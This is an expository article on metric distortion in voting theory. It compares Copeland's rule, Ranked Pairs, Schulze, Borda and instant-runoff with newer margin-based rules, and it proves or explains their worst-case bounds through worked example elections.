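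To construct one, put o at 0 and place two equally large groups of voters at 0 and 1. Put candidates one step from o at 2, two steps away at −2, three steps away at 4, four steps away at −4, and so on, alternating sides. The distances to a candidate from one voter in each group add up to 1 for o, 3 for a candidate one step away, 5 for two steps, and 7 for three. Every further step adds 2, exactly as in the upper bound.

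The ballots must also produce the right majority graph. The two large groups can cancel each other out on any pair of candidates whose majority distances to o are equal or differ by one. A few additional voters, all equally far from every candidate, can then decide those contests as the graph requires. As the two large groups grow, the additional voters' share of the social cost becomes negligible.

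If one candidate is at least two steps closer to o than another, both large groups prefer the closer one. This preference always agrees with the graph. For example, a candidate three steps from o cannot beat a candidate one step from o, because it would then be only two steps from o. The 101-voter election is a mirror image of the simplest case, with w two steps from o.

For a deterministic majority-only rule, the formula gives the best guarantee that the majority results allow for the winner. This guarantee is one more than twice the number of steps from the winner to the farthest candidate in the majority graph.

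A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate directly, so its total distance from the voters is at most 3 times the optimum. The bound rises to 5 for a member of the uncovered set, which may beat some candidates only indirectly, by beating someone who beats them. This bound doesn't depend on how many contests the member wins. In the five-candidate election, everyone is in the uncovered set, so the majority results give the same guarantee for e, which has one win, as for a, which has three.

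The guarantee is worse for candidates outside the uncovered set. Suppose there are four candidates, and w beats only x, x beats only y, y beats o and w, and o beats w and x. The shortest path from w to o takes three steps, through x and y, and w's social cost can be close to 7 times o's. Copeland's rule elects o or y, who have two wins each, rather than w, who has one.

If there is no path from the winner to some other candidate, the majority results provide no guarantee. Suppose an election has a Condorcet winner c but a majority-only rule elects someone else. Because c beats every other candidate, no path leads to c. The same majority graph could come from an election in which every voter ranks c first and is at the same point as c. Then c's social cost is 0, while the elected candidate's can be any positive number. So a deterministic majority-only rule must be Condorcet-consistent to have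 finite distortion.

### No deterministic majority-only rule can guarantee less than five

No deterministic rule that uses only majority results can improve on Copeland's guarantee, as the 101-voter election shows. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Such a rule uses no other information, so it must elect the same candidate in every election with these results. Whichever candidate it elects, we can give that candidate the role of w and assign the other two roles to match the cycle.

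| Candidate the rule elects, in the role of w | In the role of y | In the role of o |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | c |
| b | c | a |
| c | a | b |

In each row, w beats y, y beats o and o beats w. The three elections have the same majority graph, so a deterministic rule that uses only majority results elects the same candidate in all of them. In one of the elections, that candidate has 4.85 times the social cost of the best candidate. The ratio approaches 5 as the number of voters grows, so every such rule has a distortion of at least 5. Goel and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a three-candidate cycle, since these rules cannot distinguish between the three candidates.

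A tie-break based on names, ages or any other fixed order of the candidates doesn't help, because we assign the roles once we know the rule. Having more than three candidates doesn't help either, since the others can again be far away and last on every ballot.

Frank and Lederer's formula extends the lower bound of 5 from cycles of three to every majority graph, of any size, that has no Condorcet winner, not even a weak one. In such a graph, every candidate is at least two steps away from some other candidate. So whichever candidate a majority-only rule elects, there is an election with the same graph in which that candidate's total distance from the voters is nearly five times the best candidate's.

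Some elections with such a graph have a smaller worst-case ratio. Condorcet's original paradox, with three voters who rank the candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, produces the same cycle as the 101-voter election. Goel and colleagues describe the worst case for those three ballots when a wins. The first voter is at distance 1 from every candidate. The second is at distance 1 from b and c and distance 3 from a. The third is at c, which is at distance 2 from both a and b. The social cost is 6 for a and 2 for c, a ratio of 3. By symmetry, the worst case is also 3 if b or c wins.

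Both elections have the same cycle, but their ballots are very different. In Condorcet's example, each majority is 2 to 1, and all three candidates are equally safe choices. Among the 101 voters, the majorities are 51 to 50, 51 to 50 and 100 to 1, and w is a much riskier choice than y or o. The bound for one contest shows this without any knowledge of the voters' positions. Candidates y and o each have the support of at least 50 of the 101 voters in every contest, so neither can have a total distance from the voters more than 2/(50/101) − 1 = 3.04 times that of the best candidate. A majority-only rule cannot use this bound because it ignores the sizes of the majorities.

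Copeland's rule, which Munagala and Wang describe as a way of breaking ties within the uncovered set, therefore has the lowest distortion possible for a deterministic majority-only rule. Any other such rule that always elects a member of the uncovered set has the same distortion. Guaranteeing less than 5 requires either more information or randomness. Charikar and colleagues show that deterministic margin-based rules can guarantee 3.94, and Frank and Lederer prove that lotteries based on majority results alone can guarantee 4.

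## Do other Condorcet-consistent rules match Copeland's guarantee?

Some do, but Condorcet consistency alone does not bound distortion, because a Condorcet-consistent rule may elect anyone when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose a rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate with the most last places. Three voters rank a, b and c in a cycle, and all put a fourth candidate, z, last. There is no Condorcet winner, so the rule elects z. The voters could all be at distance 1 from a, b and c and 1,000 from z, which would make z's social cost 1,000 times the optimum. Moving z farther away increases this ratio without limit.

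### Rules that stay within the uncovered set

Anshelevich and colleagues point out that several other rules based on majority results share Copeland's guarantee of 5 because they always elect a member of the uncovered set. These include rules that choose from the Banks set, the bipartisan set, the minimal covering set or the tournament equilibrium set.

One can find a member of the Banks set by building a chain of candidates in which each one beats everyone below, and adding candidates at the top until nobody beats the whole chain. The top candidate, w, is that member. No candidate o can cover w, because o would then beat w and everyone w beats, including the rest of the chain, and could be added at the top.

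The bipartisan set is defined by a game in which two players each name a candidate, and the player whose candidate wins the majority vote between the two candidates wins. In equilibrium the players choose at random, and the bipartisan set contains the candidates they name with positive probability. If o covers w, a player who names o instead of w never does worse, and does better whenever the opponent names w. So no player names w in equilibrium, and w is not in the set.

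### How Ranked Pairs and the Schulze rule use margins

Ranked Pairs, which Tideman published in 1987, and the Schulze rule are margin-based. Kempe notes that many organisations use the Schulze rule, so its distortion also matters in practice.

Ranked Pairs works as follows:

1. List the pairwise victories from largest to smallest.
2. Go down the list, drawing an arrow from the winner of each contest to the loser. Skip any arrow that would complete a cycle with the arrows already drawn.
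3. Elect the candidate with no incoming arrow.

The Schulze rule instead compares paths of pairwise victories. The strength of a path is the number of voters who support its weakest victory. The rule elects a candidate whose strongest path to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest path back.

Ranked Pairs and the Schulze rule are both Condorcet-consistent. Under Ranked Pairs, a Condorcet winner's victories can't complete a cycle because no candidate beats the winner, so the rule draws an arrow for each victory. Under the Schulze rule, a majority supports the Condorcet winner's direct path to each rival, while only a minority supports the last step of any path back.

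In the 101-voter election from the previous section, w beats y by 51 to 50, y beats o by 51 to 50, and o beats w by 100 to 1. Copeland's rule may elect w, whose social cost is 4.85 times o's. Ranked Pairs first accepts o's victory over w, which is the largest. The other two victories are tied, so it accepts whichever the tie-break puts first and skips the other, which would complete the cycle. It therefore elects o or y, never w. The Schulze rule also avoids w, because w's only path to o has strength 51, while o's path to w has strength 100.

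In 2015, Anshelevich and colleagues proved that Ranked Pairs has a distortion of 3 when no majority cycle contains more than four candidates, which covers every election with up to four candidates. They conjectured that the rule guarantees a distortion of 3 in all elections, which would have been the lowest possible for a deterministic rule.

### Five candidates refute the conjecture

Goel and colleagues disproved the conjecture with a cycle of five. This is their election with 31 voters:

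| Voters | Ranking, best to worst | Distance to c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | c1, c2, c3, c4, c5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | c4, c5, c2, c3, c1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | c5, c3, c4, c1, c2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Social cost** | | **112** | **92** | **72** | **52** | **32** |

Each of the candidates c1 to c4 beats the next one in the list by 21 votes to 10. In every other contest, the higher-numbered candidate wins by 20 to 11. Ranked Pairs takes the four 21-vote victories first, and they form a chain from c1 down to c5. Every 20-vote victory runs back up this chain and would complete a cycle, so the rule skips it.

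Ranked Pairs therefore elects c1, whose social cost is 3.5 times c5's. The chain ranks the five candidates from highest social cost to lowest, which is exactly the wrong order. The Schulze rule also elects c1, because the paths down the chain have strength 21 and no path to c1 is stronger than 20.

Copeland's rule does much better here. Candidates c4 and c5 have three wins each, so the rule elects one of them, and even c4's social cost is only 1.6 times c5's. Candidate c1 isn't in the uncovered set, because it beats only c2, and c5 beats both c1 and c2.

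As the three groups grow, with the first always one voter larger than each of the others, the ratio for c1 rises towards 11/3, or about 3.67. To get a higher ratio, Goel and colleagues needed more candidates. A single long cycle, in which each voter's ranking starts one place later than the previous voter's, gives a ratio of only 3, so they combined two such cycles in an election with 2k + 1 candidates and k + 2 voters. There, c1 has a social cost of 5k + 4 and the last candidate has a social cost of k + 4. With k = 100 the ratio is 504/104 ≈ 4.85, and it approaches 5 as k grows. They concluded that the simpler Copeland rule is at least as good as Ranked Pairs in the worst case.

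### A chain of near-unanimous victories

Copeland's guarantee is much better than those of Ranked Pairs and the Schulze rule when there are many candidates. Kempe proved that the distortion of both rules grows in proportion to the square root of the number of candidates, so neither has a fixed limit.

The proof extends Goel and colleagues' construction. Number the candidates and let two voters rank them in that order. Each of the other voters cuts the list into blocks of consecutive candidates and ranks the blocks in reverse, but keeps the original order within each block. With 16 candidates and four such voters, for example, one of them ranks the candidates like this:

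- 16
- 12, 13, 14, 15
- 8, 9, 10, 11
- 4, 5, 6, 7
- 1, 2, 3

The other voters cut the list in different places, so only one voter cuts between any two neighbouring candidates. If k voters reverse their blocks, each candidate beats the next by k + 1 votes to 1. Every other pairwise victory has at most k votes. Ranked Pairs and the Schulze rule therefore follow the chain of victories between neighbours and elect candidate 1, even though all k voters who reversed their blocks prefer the last candidate.

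Kempe puts each of the k voters at distance 1 from the candidates in her top block, 3 from those in the second, 5 from those in the third, and so on. The two remaining voters are equally far from every candidate, at distance 10 when k = 20 and there are 200 candidates. In that example, candidate 1 has a social cost of 438 and the last candidate has a social cost of 40, a ratio of almost 11. With m candidates, the ratio is at least √(m/2), or about 0.71√m.

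Every victory in the chain is nearly unanimous, but a different voter dissents from each one, so by the end all but two voters have dissented somewhere. Under Ranked Pairs and the Schulze rule, a chain's strength is that of its weakest victory, however long the chain is, so the accumulated dissent has no effect.

Kempe's upper bound limits how much harm this can do. If either rule elects w although o beats w, there must be a chain of victories from w to o, each at least as large as o's victory over w.

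1. If at least a share 1/√(2m) of the voters prefer w to o, the bound for one contest limits w's social cost to 2√(2m) − 1 times o's.
2. If fewer voters than that prefer w to o, then fewer than a share 1/√(2m) dissent from any link in the chain. Over √(m/2) consecutive links, the dissenters make up at most half of the voters, so at least half prefer the candidate at the start of that stretch to the candidate at its end. The chain has at most m candidates, so about √(2m) of these stretches lead from w to o. Each is a majority step, which adds 2 to the bound, and w's social cost is at most about 1 + 2√(2m) times o's.

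Either way, the limit is roughly 2.83√m for large m.

How much this matters depends on the number of candidates. With three or four, Ranked Pairs has the better guarantee, since its distortion is 3 and Copeland's can approach 5 with just three candidates. In Kempe's family of elections, the distortion of Ranked Pairs first exceeds 5 at 50 candidates. A club electing a president from four nominees therefore has no reason to prefer Copeland's rule on these grounds, but someone choosing among hundreds of proposals does.

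### Knockouts

Copeland's rule needs the result of every pairwise contest. A knockout tournament needs far fewer, and it is also Condorcet-consistent, because a Condorcet winner never loses. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2022), in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information*, study the version in which the remaining candidates are paired off in each round and the losers drop out. With m candidates, this tournament takes m − 1 contests, and its distortion grows with the logarithm of m.

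This follows from the step-counting bound in the previous section. A tournament with 16 candidates has four rounds. Every eliminated candidate lost to one who either won the tournament or lost in a later round, so at most four majority steps lead from the winner to any other candidate. The winner's social cost is therefore at most 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 times the optimum. The tournament takes 15 pairwise votes, while Copeland's rule needs 120 to guarantee a factor of 5.

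The order of the contests makes a large difference. Llull's elimination method, in which each winner faces the next candidate in line, also takes 15 votes. If each newcomer beats the current winner but would lose to every candidate eliminated earlier, the shortest path from the final winner to the first candidate has 15 steps, and the ratio can come close to 31.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that any rule that relies on fewer than m − 1 pairwise comparisons, the number in a knockout tournament, has unbounded distortion, even if it uses randomness.

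### Rules that can reject a Condorcet winner

Most familiar voting rules are not Condorcet-consistent, and their guarantees are generally worse. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the Borda count has the same distortion as plurality voting, 2m − 1, even though Borda uses each voter's full ranking.

The upper bound for Borda follows from the bound for one contest. If a share p of the voters prefer the Borda winner w to o, they each give w at most m − 1 points more than o, and the other voters each give o at least one point more than w. For w to win, p(m − 1) must be at least 1 − p, so p is at least 1/m, which gives an upper bound of 2m − 1.

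In one election where Borda does this badly, candidate o is at 1 and nine rivals are at −1. There are 89 voters at o and ten at the midpoint, 0. The 89 rank o first and one rival, w, second. The ten are equally far from every candidate, so they may rank w first and o last. Candidate w gets 10 × 9 + 89 × 8 = 802 points and o gets 89 × 9 = 801, so w wins. The social cost of w is 188, against 10 for o.

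Nearly 90% of the voters are exactly at o, and o is the Condorcet winner. Borda rejects o because of the eight other candidates, none of whom can win. The ten voters rank all eight between w and o, so each gives w a lead of nine points, while each of o's 89 supporters gives o a lead of only one. *Metric distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) attributes the linear growth of Borda's distortion to this vulnerability to irrelevant alternatives.

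For two other points systems, k-approval and veto, no bound on distortion depends only on the number of candidates, m. Under k-approval, each voter gives one point to each of her top k candidates, with 1 < k < m. Under veto, she gives one point to every candidate except her last choice. With three candidates, veto and 2-approval are the same rule. Suppose 99 voters are at o and rank o first and w second, and one voter midway between o and w ranks o last. Then w gets 100 points to o's 99, and w's social cost is 199 times o's. In general, the distortion of these rules is 2n − 1, where n is the number of voters.

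No choice of points avoids the problem entirely. Skowron and Elkind, in *Social Choice Under Metric Preferences*, prove that every rule that gives points for positions on the ballot has a distortion of at least

$$1+2\sqrt{\ln m-1}$$

With 149 or more candidates, this is above 5. Their examples all place the voters and candidates on a line, where a Condorcet-consistent rule with a sensible tie-break guarantees a distortion of at most 3. They also show that the harmonic rule, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, does better than Borda. Its distortion grows more slowly than m, though not by much.

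Instant-runoff voting comes closer to Copeland's guarantee. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next surviving choice. Skowron and Elkind prove that its distortion grows no faster than the logarithm of m.

To see why, suppose that well over two thirds of the voters are close to the best candidate, o, but a distant candidate w wins. The rule must eliminate every candidate near o first. Whenever it eliminates a candidate with many of the central voters' ballots, every surviving candidate farther out must have at least as many ballots. Those ballots can only come from the minority of voters who are not near o, so there can be only a few such candidates. If we draw rings around o, the number of surviving candidates has to fall by roughly half or more every second ring. With m candidates, this can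 continue only for a number of rings proportional to log m, which limits how far w can be from o.

Skowron and Elkind also give a lower bound, which grows like the square root of log m, so the distortion of instant-runoff voting has no fixed limit either. But the ratio in their example exceeds 5 only when there are more than a trillion candidates, so we learn little from it about how the rule compares with Copeland's on a ballot of ordinary length.

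| Rule | Information it uses | Condorcet-consistent? | Distortion with m candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Majority results | Yes | 5 |
| Banks, bipartisan, minimal covering and tournament equilibrium sets | Majority results | Yes | 5 |
| Knockout in rounds | m − 1 majority results | Yes | Grows like log m |
| Ranked Pairs, Schulze | Margins | Yes | Between about 0.71√m and 2.83√m for large m |
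| Instant-runoff | Rankings | No | Grows at least like √(log m) and at most like log m |
| Borda | Margins | No | 2m − 1 |
| Plurality | First choices | No | 2m − 1 |
| k-approval, veto | Top k choices, or last choices | No | 2n − 1 for n voters |

### Why Copeland's rule became the benchmark

Cai and colleagues call it surprising that Copeland's rule, among the oldest on record, has the best distortion of any deterministic rule that predates the metric distortion framework. The uncovered-set rules also have a distortion of 5, but Copeland's rule is much easier to explain and compute because it only requires counting pairwise wins.

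For several years, researchers knew of no rule with a better guarantee than Copeland's distortion bound of 5. Ranked Pairs had seemed most likely to close the gap between 5 and the lower bound of 3. After it failed to do so, Goel and colleagues conjectured that no margin-based rule could have a distortion below 5. Munagala and Wang disproved this in 2019 by designing a margin-based rule with a distortion of at most 4.236.

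Skowron and Elkind observe that organisations rarely use the rules with constant distortion, such as Copeland's, so they studied points systems and instant-runoff voting instead.

Borda, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze rule all use the margins that Copeland's rule discards, yet with many candidates all three have worse guarantees than Copeland's. Rules designed to limit distortion, which these three were not, do gain from the margins. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) proves a guarantee of 3.83, the best so far for a deterministic margin-based rule.

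## How much does it help to know the size of each majority?

Knowing the margins lowers the best known distortion guarantee for a deterministic rule from 5 to 3.83. No deterministic rule that uses only the margins can guarantee less than 3.18, while full ballots allow a guarantee of 3. The margins help because Copeland's rule comes close to 5 only when both contests linking its winner to the best candidate are almost tied.

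### Two clear victories

Suppose that a share of at least θ of the voters prefer w to y, and at least θ prefer y to o. Charikar and colleagues prove that

$$SC(w)\le\left(\frac{4}{\theta}-3\right)SC(o)$$

The distance argument for the factor of five also gives this bound. As before, D is the distance between w and o.

1. With a share of θ in place of one half, that argument shows that the average distance to o is at least θD/2.
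2. At least 2θ − 1 of the voters have both preferences. They prefer w to o, so they lose nothing if w replaces o. The others, at most 2 − 2θ of the voters, lose at most D each.
3. The average loss is therefore at most (2 − 2θ)D. By step 1, D is at most 2/θ times the average distance to o, so the average loss is at most 4/θ − 4 times that distance.

Without step 2, every voter might lose D, and the bound would be 2/θ + 1, which is Kempe's earlier result for two steps. The newer bound is lower because two large majorities must overlap.

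| Share behind each victory | One step | Two steps | Two steps, Kempe's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 2.64 | 4.27 | 4.64 |
| 0.6 | 2.33 | 3.67 | 4.33 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 3.67 |

With two-thirds majorities, a candidate who needs two steps has the same guarantee as a Condorcet winner. Every majority in Condorcet's three-voter paradox is 2 to 1, so the worst case there is 3.

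It also means that Copeland's rule has a lower distortion bound in small committees. When the number of voters n is odd, the narrowest majority is (n + 1)/(2n) of the voters, and the two-step bound becomes 5 − 8/(n + 1). This bound is 3 for three voters, 4 for seven and 4.92 for 101.

Copeland's rule ignores the margins, so it cannot favour a candidate whose victories are large. But a rule can't simply require large victories either, because some elections have none. For example, if two candidates split the voters 51 to 50, neither has a 60% majority.

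### A higher bar for defeats

Munagala and Wang's solution was to require a large majority at one of the two steps and accept a minority at the other. Their weighted uncovered set has a threshold β of at least one half. A candidate w belongs to the set if, for every rival o, one of these conditions holds:

- At least 1 − β of the voters prefer w to o.
- There is a candidate y such that at least 1 − β of the voters prefer w to y and at least β prefer y to o.

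When β is 1/2, this is the ordinary uncovered set. Munagala and Wang set β to about 0.618, so the shares are 38.2% and 61.8%.

Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, give a short proof that works for any threshold. The idea is to divide the distance from o to w into two parts, E and D − E, where E is again the distance between y and o. By the reasoning used for the factor of five, twice the average distance to o is at least

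$$\beta E+(1-\beta)(D-E)$$

If w replaces o, a voter who prefers w to y loses at most E, because w is no farther from her than y is. Any other voter loses at most D. The average loss is therefore at most

$$E+\beta(D-E)$$

The E part of the loss is 1/β times the E part of the cost, and the D − E part of the loss is β/(1 − β) times the D − E part of the cost. The distortion is therefore at most the larger of 1 + 2/β and 1 + 2β/(1 − β). The direct case, in which a fraction 1 − β of the voters prefer w to o, also gives the bound 1 + 2β/(1 − β).

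Raising β improves the bound when y is far from o and weakens the bound when y is close to o. At β = 0.55 the two bounds are 4.64 and 3.44, and at β = 0.65 they are 4.08 and 4.71. They are equal when β² = 1 − β, which gives β = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Both bounds are then 2 + √5, or about 4.236.

Munagala and Wang proved indirectly that the set is never empty. Charikar and colleagues later pointed out that a version of Copeland's rule finds a member. It elects the candidate with the fewest heavy defeats, where a defeat is heavy if more than 61.8% of voters prefer the rival. If a candidate w were outside the set because of a rival o, w would be heavily defeated by o and by everyone who heavily defeats o. So w would have more heavy defeats than o and could not win.

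In the 101-voter election from earlier, w is the only candidate with a heavy defeat, losing to o by 100 to 1. This rule therefore elects y or o, while Copeland's rule may elect w.

A higher threshold can also let the less popular candidate win. In a two-candidate election with a 60–40 split, neither candidate has a heavy defeat, so a fixed tie-break may elect the one with 40%. With a split of 61.8 to 38.2, this mistake can raise the distortion to the full 4.236. Munagala and Wang show that changing the threshold doesn't help if the tie-break may select any member of the set. But electing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one avoids the mistake and never weakens a deterministic rule's guarantee.

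### Near and far candidates

Getting below 4.236 required a test that could take more than two contests into account without adding a penalty for each. Charikar and colleagues found one based on each candidate's distance from o. Let s(a, b) be the share of voters who prefer a to b. For any distance t smaller than D, a candidate is near if it is within t of o and far otherwise, so o is near and w is far.

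- A voter who ranks w above some near candidate c loses at most t if w replaces o, because d(i, w) ≤ d(i, c) ≤ d(i, o) + t. So only voters who rank every near candidate above w can lose more than t. Their share is at most s(a, w) for any near candidate a.
- A voter who ranks some far candidate b above o is more than t/2 from o, because the distance from b to o is at most d(i, b) + d(i, o), which is at most 2d(i, o). The share of such voters is at least s(b, o).

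Suppose that for every t there is a near candidate a and a far candidate b with s(a, w) ≤ λs(b, o). Then the share of voters who lose more than t is at most λ times the share for whom twice the distance to o is more than t. Integrating over t gives a total loss of at most 2λSC(o), so SC(w) ≤ (1 + 2λ)SC(o).

The candidates' distances from o are unknown, so the rule has to check every way of dividing the candidates into a near group containing o and a far group containing w. It needs only the margins to do this.

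This test gives a quick proof of one of Munagala and Wang's results. If the candidates can be arranged in a ring so that moving every candidate one place along leaves the table of margins unchanged, then every candidate's social cost is at most 3 times the optimum. Some rotation of the ring takes w to o. Repeating that rotation from o eventually leads to w, so at some step it must take a near candidate a to a far candidate b. Since the rotation leaves the margins unchanged, s(a, w) = s(b, o), and the test holds with λ = 1.

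### Proxies and the Unblanketed Set

The test becomes more powerful when another candidate, y, serves as a proxy for o. Suppose many voters prefer y to o. If y is close to o, comparing w with y is almost as good as comparing w with o. If y is far from o, all those voters are far from o too.

The proof splits the values of t at E, the distance from y to o. Below E, it uses only the voters who prefer y to o, and it needs s(o, w) ≤ λs(y, o). This leaves the voters who prefer o to y, whose distances to o can be counted against values of t above E. If one of these voters ranks a far candidate b above y, twice her distance to o is at least the distance from b to o minus E, which is exactly enough to cover the values of t between E and b's distance from o. Above E, the test can therefore use s(b, y) as well as s(b, o).

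In 2025, Charikar and colleagues used this to design the Unblanketed Set rule. A candidate w qualifies if, for every rival o, there is a proxy y that meets certain conditions. The proxy must be o itself or a candidate whom at least 68.2% of the voters prefer to o. In addition, one of the following must hold:

- At least 46.6% of the voters prefer w to y.
- At least 31.8% prefer w to y, and there is a fourth candidate z such that at least 53.4% prefer w to z and at least 46.6% prefer z to y.

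At least one candidate always qualifies, and the rule elects a qualifying candidate. With these thresholds, λ is the solution of λ³ = λ² + 1, about 1.466, so the distortion is at most 3.9312.

Charikar and colleagues explain why the proof doesn't extend to a chain of proxies, each standing in for the one before. It might have to count one voter's cost towards two separate stretches of the distance from o to w, when that cost is only large enough to cover the longer one. If the extension worked, it would show that Ranked Pairs has a distortion of 3, which is false.

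### Why a longer path need not weaken the bound

The Path-Unblanketed Set rule, which Lin and Wang introduced in 2026, keeps a single proxy y but allows any number of other candidates between w and y. For a given w and y, draw an arrow from b to a whenever

$$s(a,w)\le\lambda\,s(b,y)$$

These arrows mark pairs of candidates that would satisfy the test if b were far from o and a were near, not majority victories. A candidate w qualifies if, for every rival o, a path of arrows leads from w to a proxy y that is either o itself or satisfies s(o, w) ≤ λs(y, o).

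The path starts at w, which is far, and ends at y, which is near. However we divide the other candidates into far and near, at least one arrow on the path leads from a far candidate to a near one, and that arrow alone satisfies the test for that division. The bound is therefore 1 + 2λ for a path of any length, but the bound based on majority distance rises by 2 with every step, and Kempe's bounds for chains of larger majorities also grow with the length of the chain.

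The 31-voter election on which Ranked Pairs did poorly shows the difference that knowing the size of each majority makes. Each of the candidates c1 to c4 beats the next by 21 to 10, and in every other contest the higher-numbered candidate wins by 20 to 11. The shortest path from c2 to c5 in the majority graph has three steps, through c3 and c4, so majority results alone guarantee only a factor of 7. For the path test, c4 can serve as the proxy for c5.

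| What the test needs | Votes on the left | Votes on the right |
|---|---|---|
| c4 is a suitable proxy: s(c5, c2) ≤ λs(c4, c5) | 20 | 21 |
| Arrow from c2 to c3: s(c3, c2) ≤ λs(c2, c4) | 10 | 11 |
| Arrow from c3 to c4: s(c4, c2) ≤ λs(c3, c4) | 20 | 21 |

All three inequalities hold with λ = 1, so c2's social cost is at most 3 times c5's. With the distances given earlier, the ratio is 2.875. c2 has no direct arrow to c4 at λ = 1, because that would require 20 to be at most 11.

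Lin and Wang set λ to √2, which gives a guarantee of 1 + 2√2, or about 3.828. At that value, c2, c3, c4 and c5 qualify. Candidate c1, whom Ranked Pairs and the Schulze rule elect, does not qualify because the only suitable proxies for c5 are c4 and c5 itself, and the arrows from c1 lead no farther than c2.

To prove that someone always qualifies, Lin and Wang suppose that every candidate fails against some rival. Tracing these failures back from candidate to candidate produces a cycle, and the missing arrows put limits on the shares around it. They show that at least one of three things must then happen:

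- Two shares s(a, b) and s(b, a) are both below 1/λ².
- Two such shares add up to more than λ² − 1.
- A share exceeds an upper limit that the same cycle imposes on it.

When λ is √2, 1/λ² is 1/2 and λ² − 1 is 1. But s(a, b) and s(b, a) always add up to 1, so the first two outcomes are impossible. The third also leads to a contradiction, so some candidate must qualify. A computer can find one quickly, since the number of graphs to check grows only with the square of the number of candidates.

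The rule's distortion can reach 3.828 even with two candidates. If 58.6% of the voters prefer o and 41.4% prefer w, both candidates qualify, and a fixed tie-break may elect w. As with the weighted uncovered set, electing the Condorcet winner when one exists rules out this example. Nobody has shown that 3.828 is still the worst case with that change.

### Different ballots with the same margins

Different ballots can produce the same table of margins, which limits what any margin-based rule can achieve. Suppose that for each candidate, some set of ballots and distances makes that candidate a poor choice, and that all of these sets produce the same table. A deterministic rule that uses only the table must elect the same candidate in every case, and that candidate is a poor choice in at least one of them.

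A symmetrical cycle of three candidates was enough to prove the lower bound of 5 for majority-only rules. But a table of margins that gives a lower bound above 3 must be asymmetrical, as the ring argument showed. It also needs at least five candidates, because Ranked Pairs guarantees distortion of at most 3 with up to four.

Charikar and colleagues found a suitable table with five candidates, numbered 0 to 4 and arranged in a ring. Candidate 4 beats candidate 0 with 60.7% of the vote, 0 beats 1 with 64.1%, 1 beats 2 with 67.7%, 2 beats 3 with 71.6%, and 3 beats 4 with 75.6%. Each winning share after the first is about 1.056 times the one before.

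If the rule elects candidate 1, these could be the ballots and distances:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst | Distance to 0 | Distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.3% | 0 first, then various orders | 0 | 2 |
| 35.9% | 1, 2, 3, 4, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11.3% | 2, 3, 4, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 13.5% | 4, 2, 3, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Average** | | **0.607** | **1.889** |

The ratio is 1 + 2 × 0.641/0.607, or about 3.11, and it depends on how much larger 0's victory over 1 is than 4's victory over 0. The 60.7% of voters who prefer 4 to 0 must rank 0 below first place, and they can't be at 0's position if their preference is strict. In these ballots everyone else ranks 0 first, which keeps the average distance to 0 as low as this layout allows. The same layout works against candidates 2, 3 and 4, with different ballots each time, because the victories keep growing by the same factor.

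The growth has to stop somewhere, because the ring closes. Candidate 4's victory over 0 is the smallest of the five, so the case against candidate 0 needs a different layout:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst | Distance to 4 | Distance to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.9% | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.4% | 1, 0, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.9% | 2, 3, 4, 0, 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 28.4% | 3, 4, 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 24.4% | 4, 2, 3, 0, 1 | 0 | 4 |
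| **Average** | | **1.149** | **3.577** |

The ratio is again 3.11. Both sets of ballots produce the same results in all ten contests, which therefore don't show whether the rule should avoid candidate 0 or candidate 1. To more digits, the lower bound is about 3.1128.

This bound means that deterministic rules cannot guarantee a distortion of 3 from the margins alone, though they can from full rankings. Maximal lotteries, which are randomised, do guarantee 3 from the margins alone.

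Charikar and colleagues doubted that a longer ring would improve the bound, because growing victories leave less freedom in the other contests. But Lin and Wang used a computer search to raise it to 3.1828 with 17 candidates. Their proof consists of 17 sets of ballots, one against each candidate, containing 1,810 weighted rankings in total. All the sets give the same vote shares in each of the 136 pairwise contests. They checked this with exact arithmetic, so rounding errors cannot affect the result. GPT-based tools from OpenAI played a primary role in designing the search and writing the verification code.

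### What remains open

The same paper improves the upper bound for elections with five or six candidates. With so few candidates, a computer can check every way a cycle of failures might arise. A cycle of three has 216 patterns, and for longer cycles the program discards whole families of patterns as soon as their inequalities conflict. When λ is about 1.167, the program rules out every pattern, so the Path-Unblanketed Set rule with that value guarantees a distortion of at most 3.3346 in these elections.

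| Number of candidates | Lowest distortion a deterministic margin-based rule can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 3 |
| 5 or 6 | Between 3.1128 and 3.3346 |
| 7 to 16 | Between 3.1128 and 3.8284 |
| 17 or more | Between 3.1828 and 3.8284 |

For a ballot of ordinary length, most of the gap between Copeland's distortion of 5 and the ideal of 3 comes from ignoring the margins. With six candidates, a rule that uses the margins can remove at least 83% of that gap.

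With more candidates, the true limit could be anywhere in a fairly wide range. One reason to expect a lower upper bound is that Lin and Wang's existence proof assumes only one thing about margins, that s(a, b) and s(b, a) add up to 1. Margins from real ballots must meet further conditions. For example, s(a, b) + s(b, c) + s(c, a) can be at most 2, because no voter can hold all three preferences at once. Lin and Wang suggest using such conditions, or several proxies together, to improve the bound.

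### Comparing more than two candidates at a time

Another way to reduce distortion is to collect slightly more information. Suppose a rule can use the share of voters who rank each group of k candidates in each possible order. When k is 2, these shares are the table of margins. Charikar and colleagues show that the distortion of the best deterministic rule of this kind approaches 3 as k grows. They note that developers of language models sometimes collect such data by asking people to rank between four and nine outputs.

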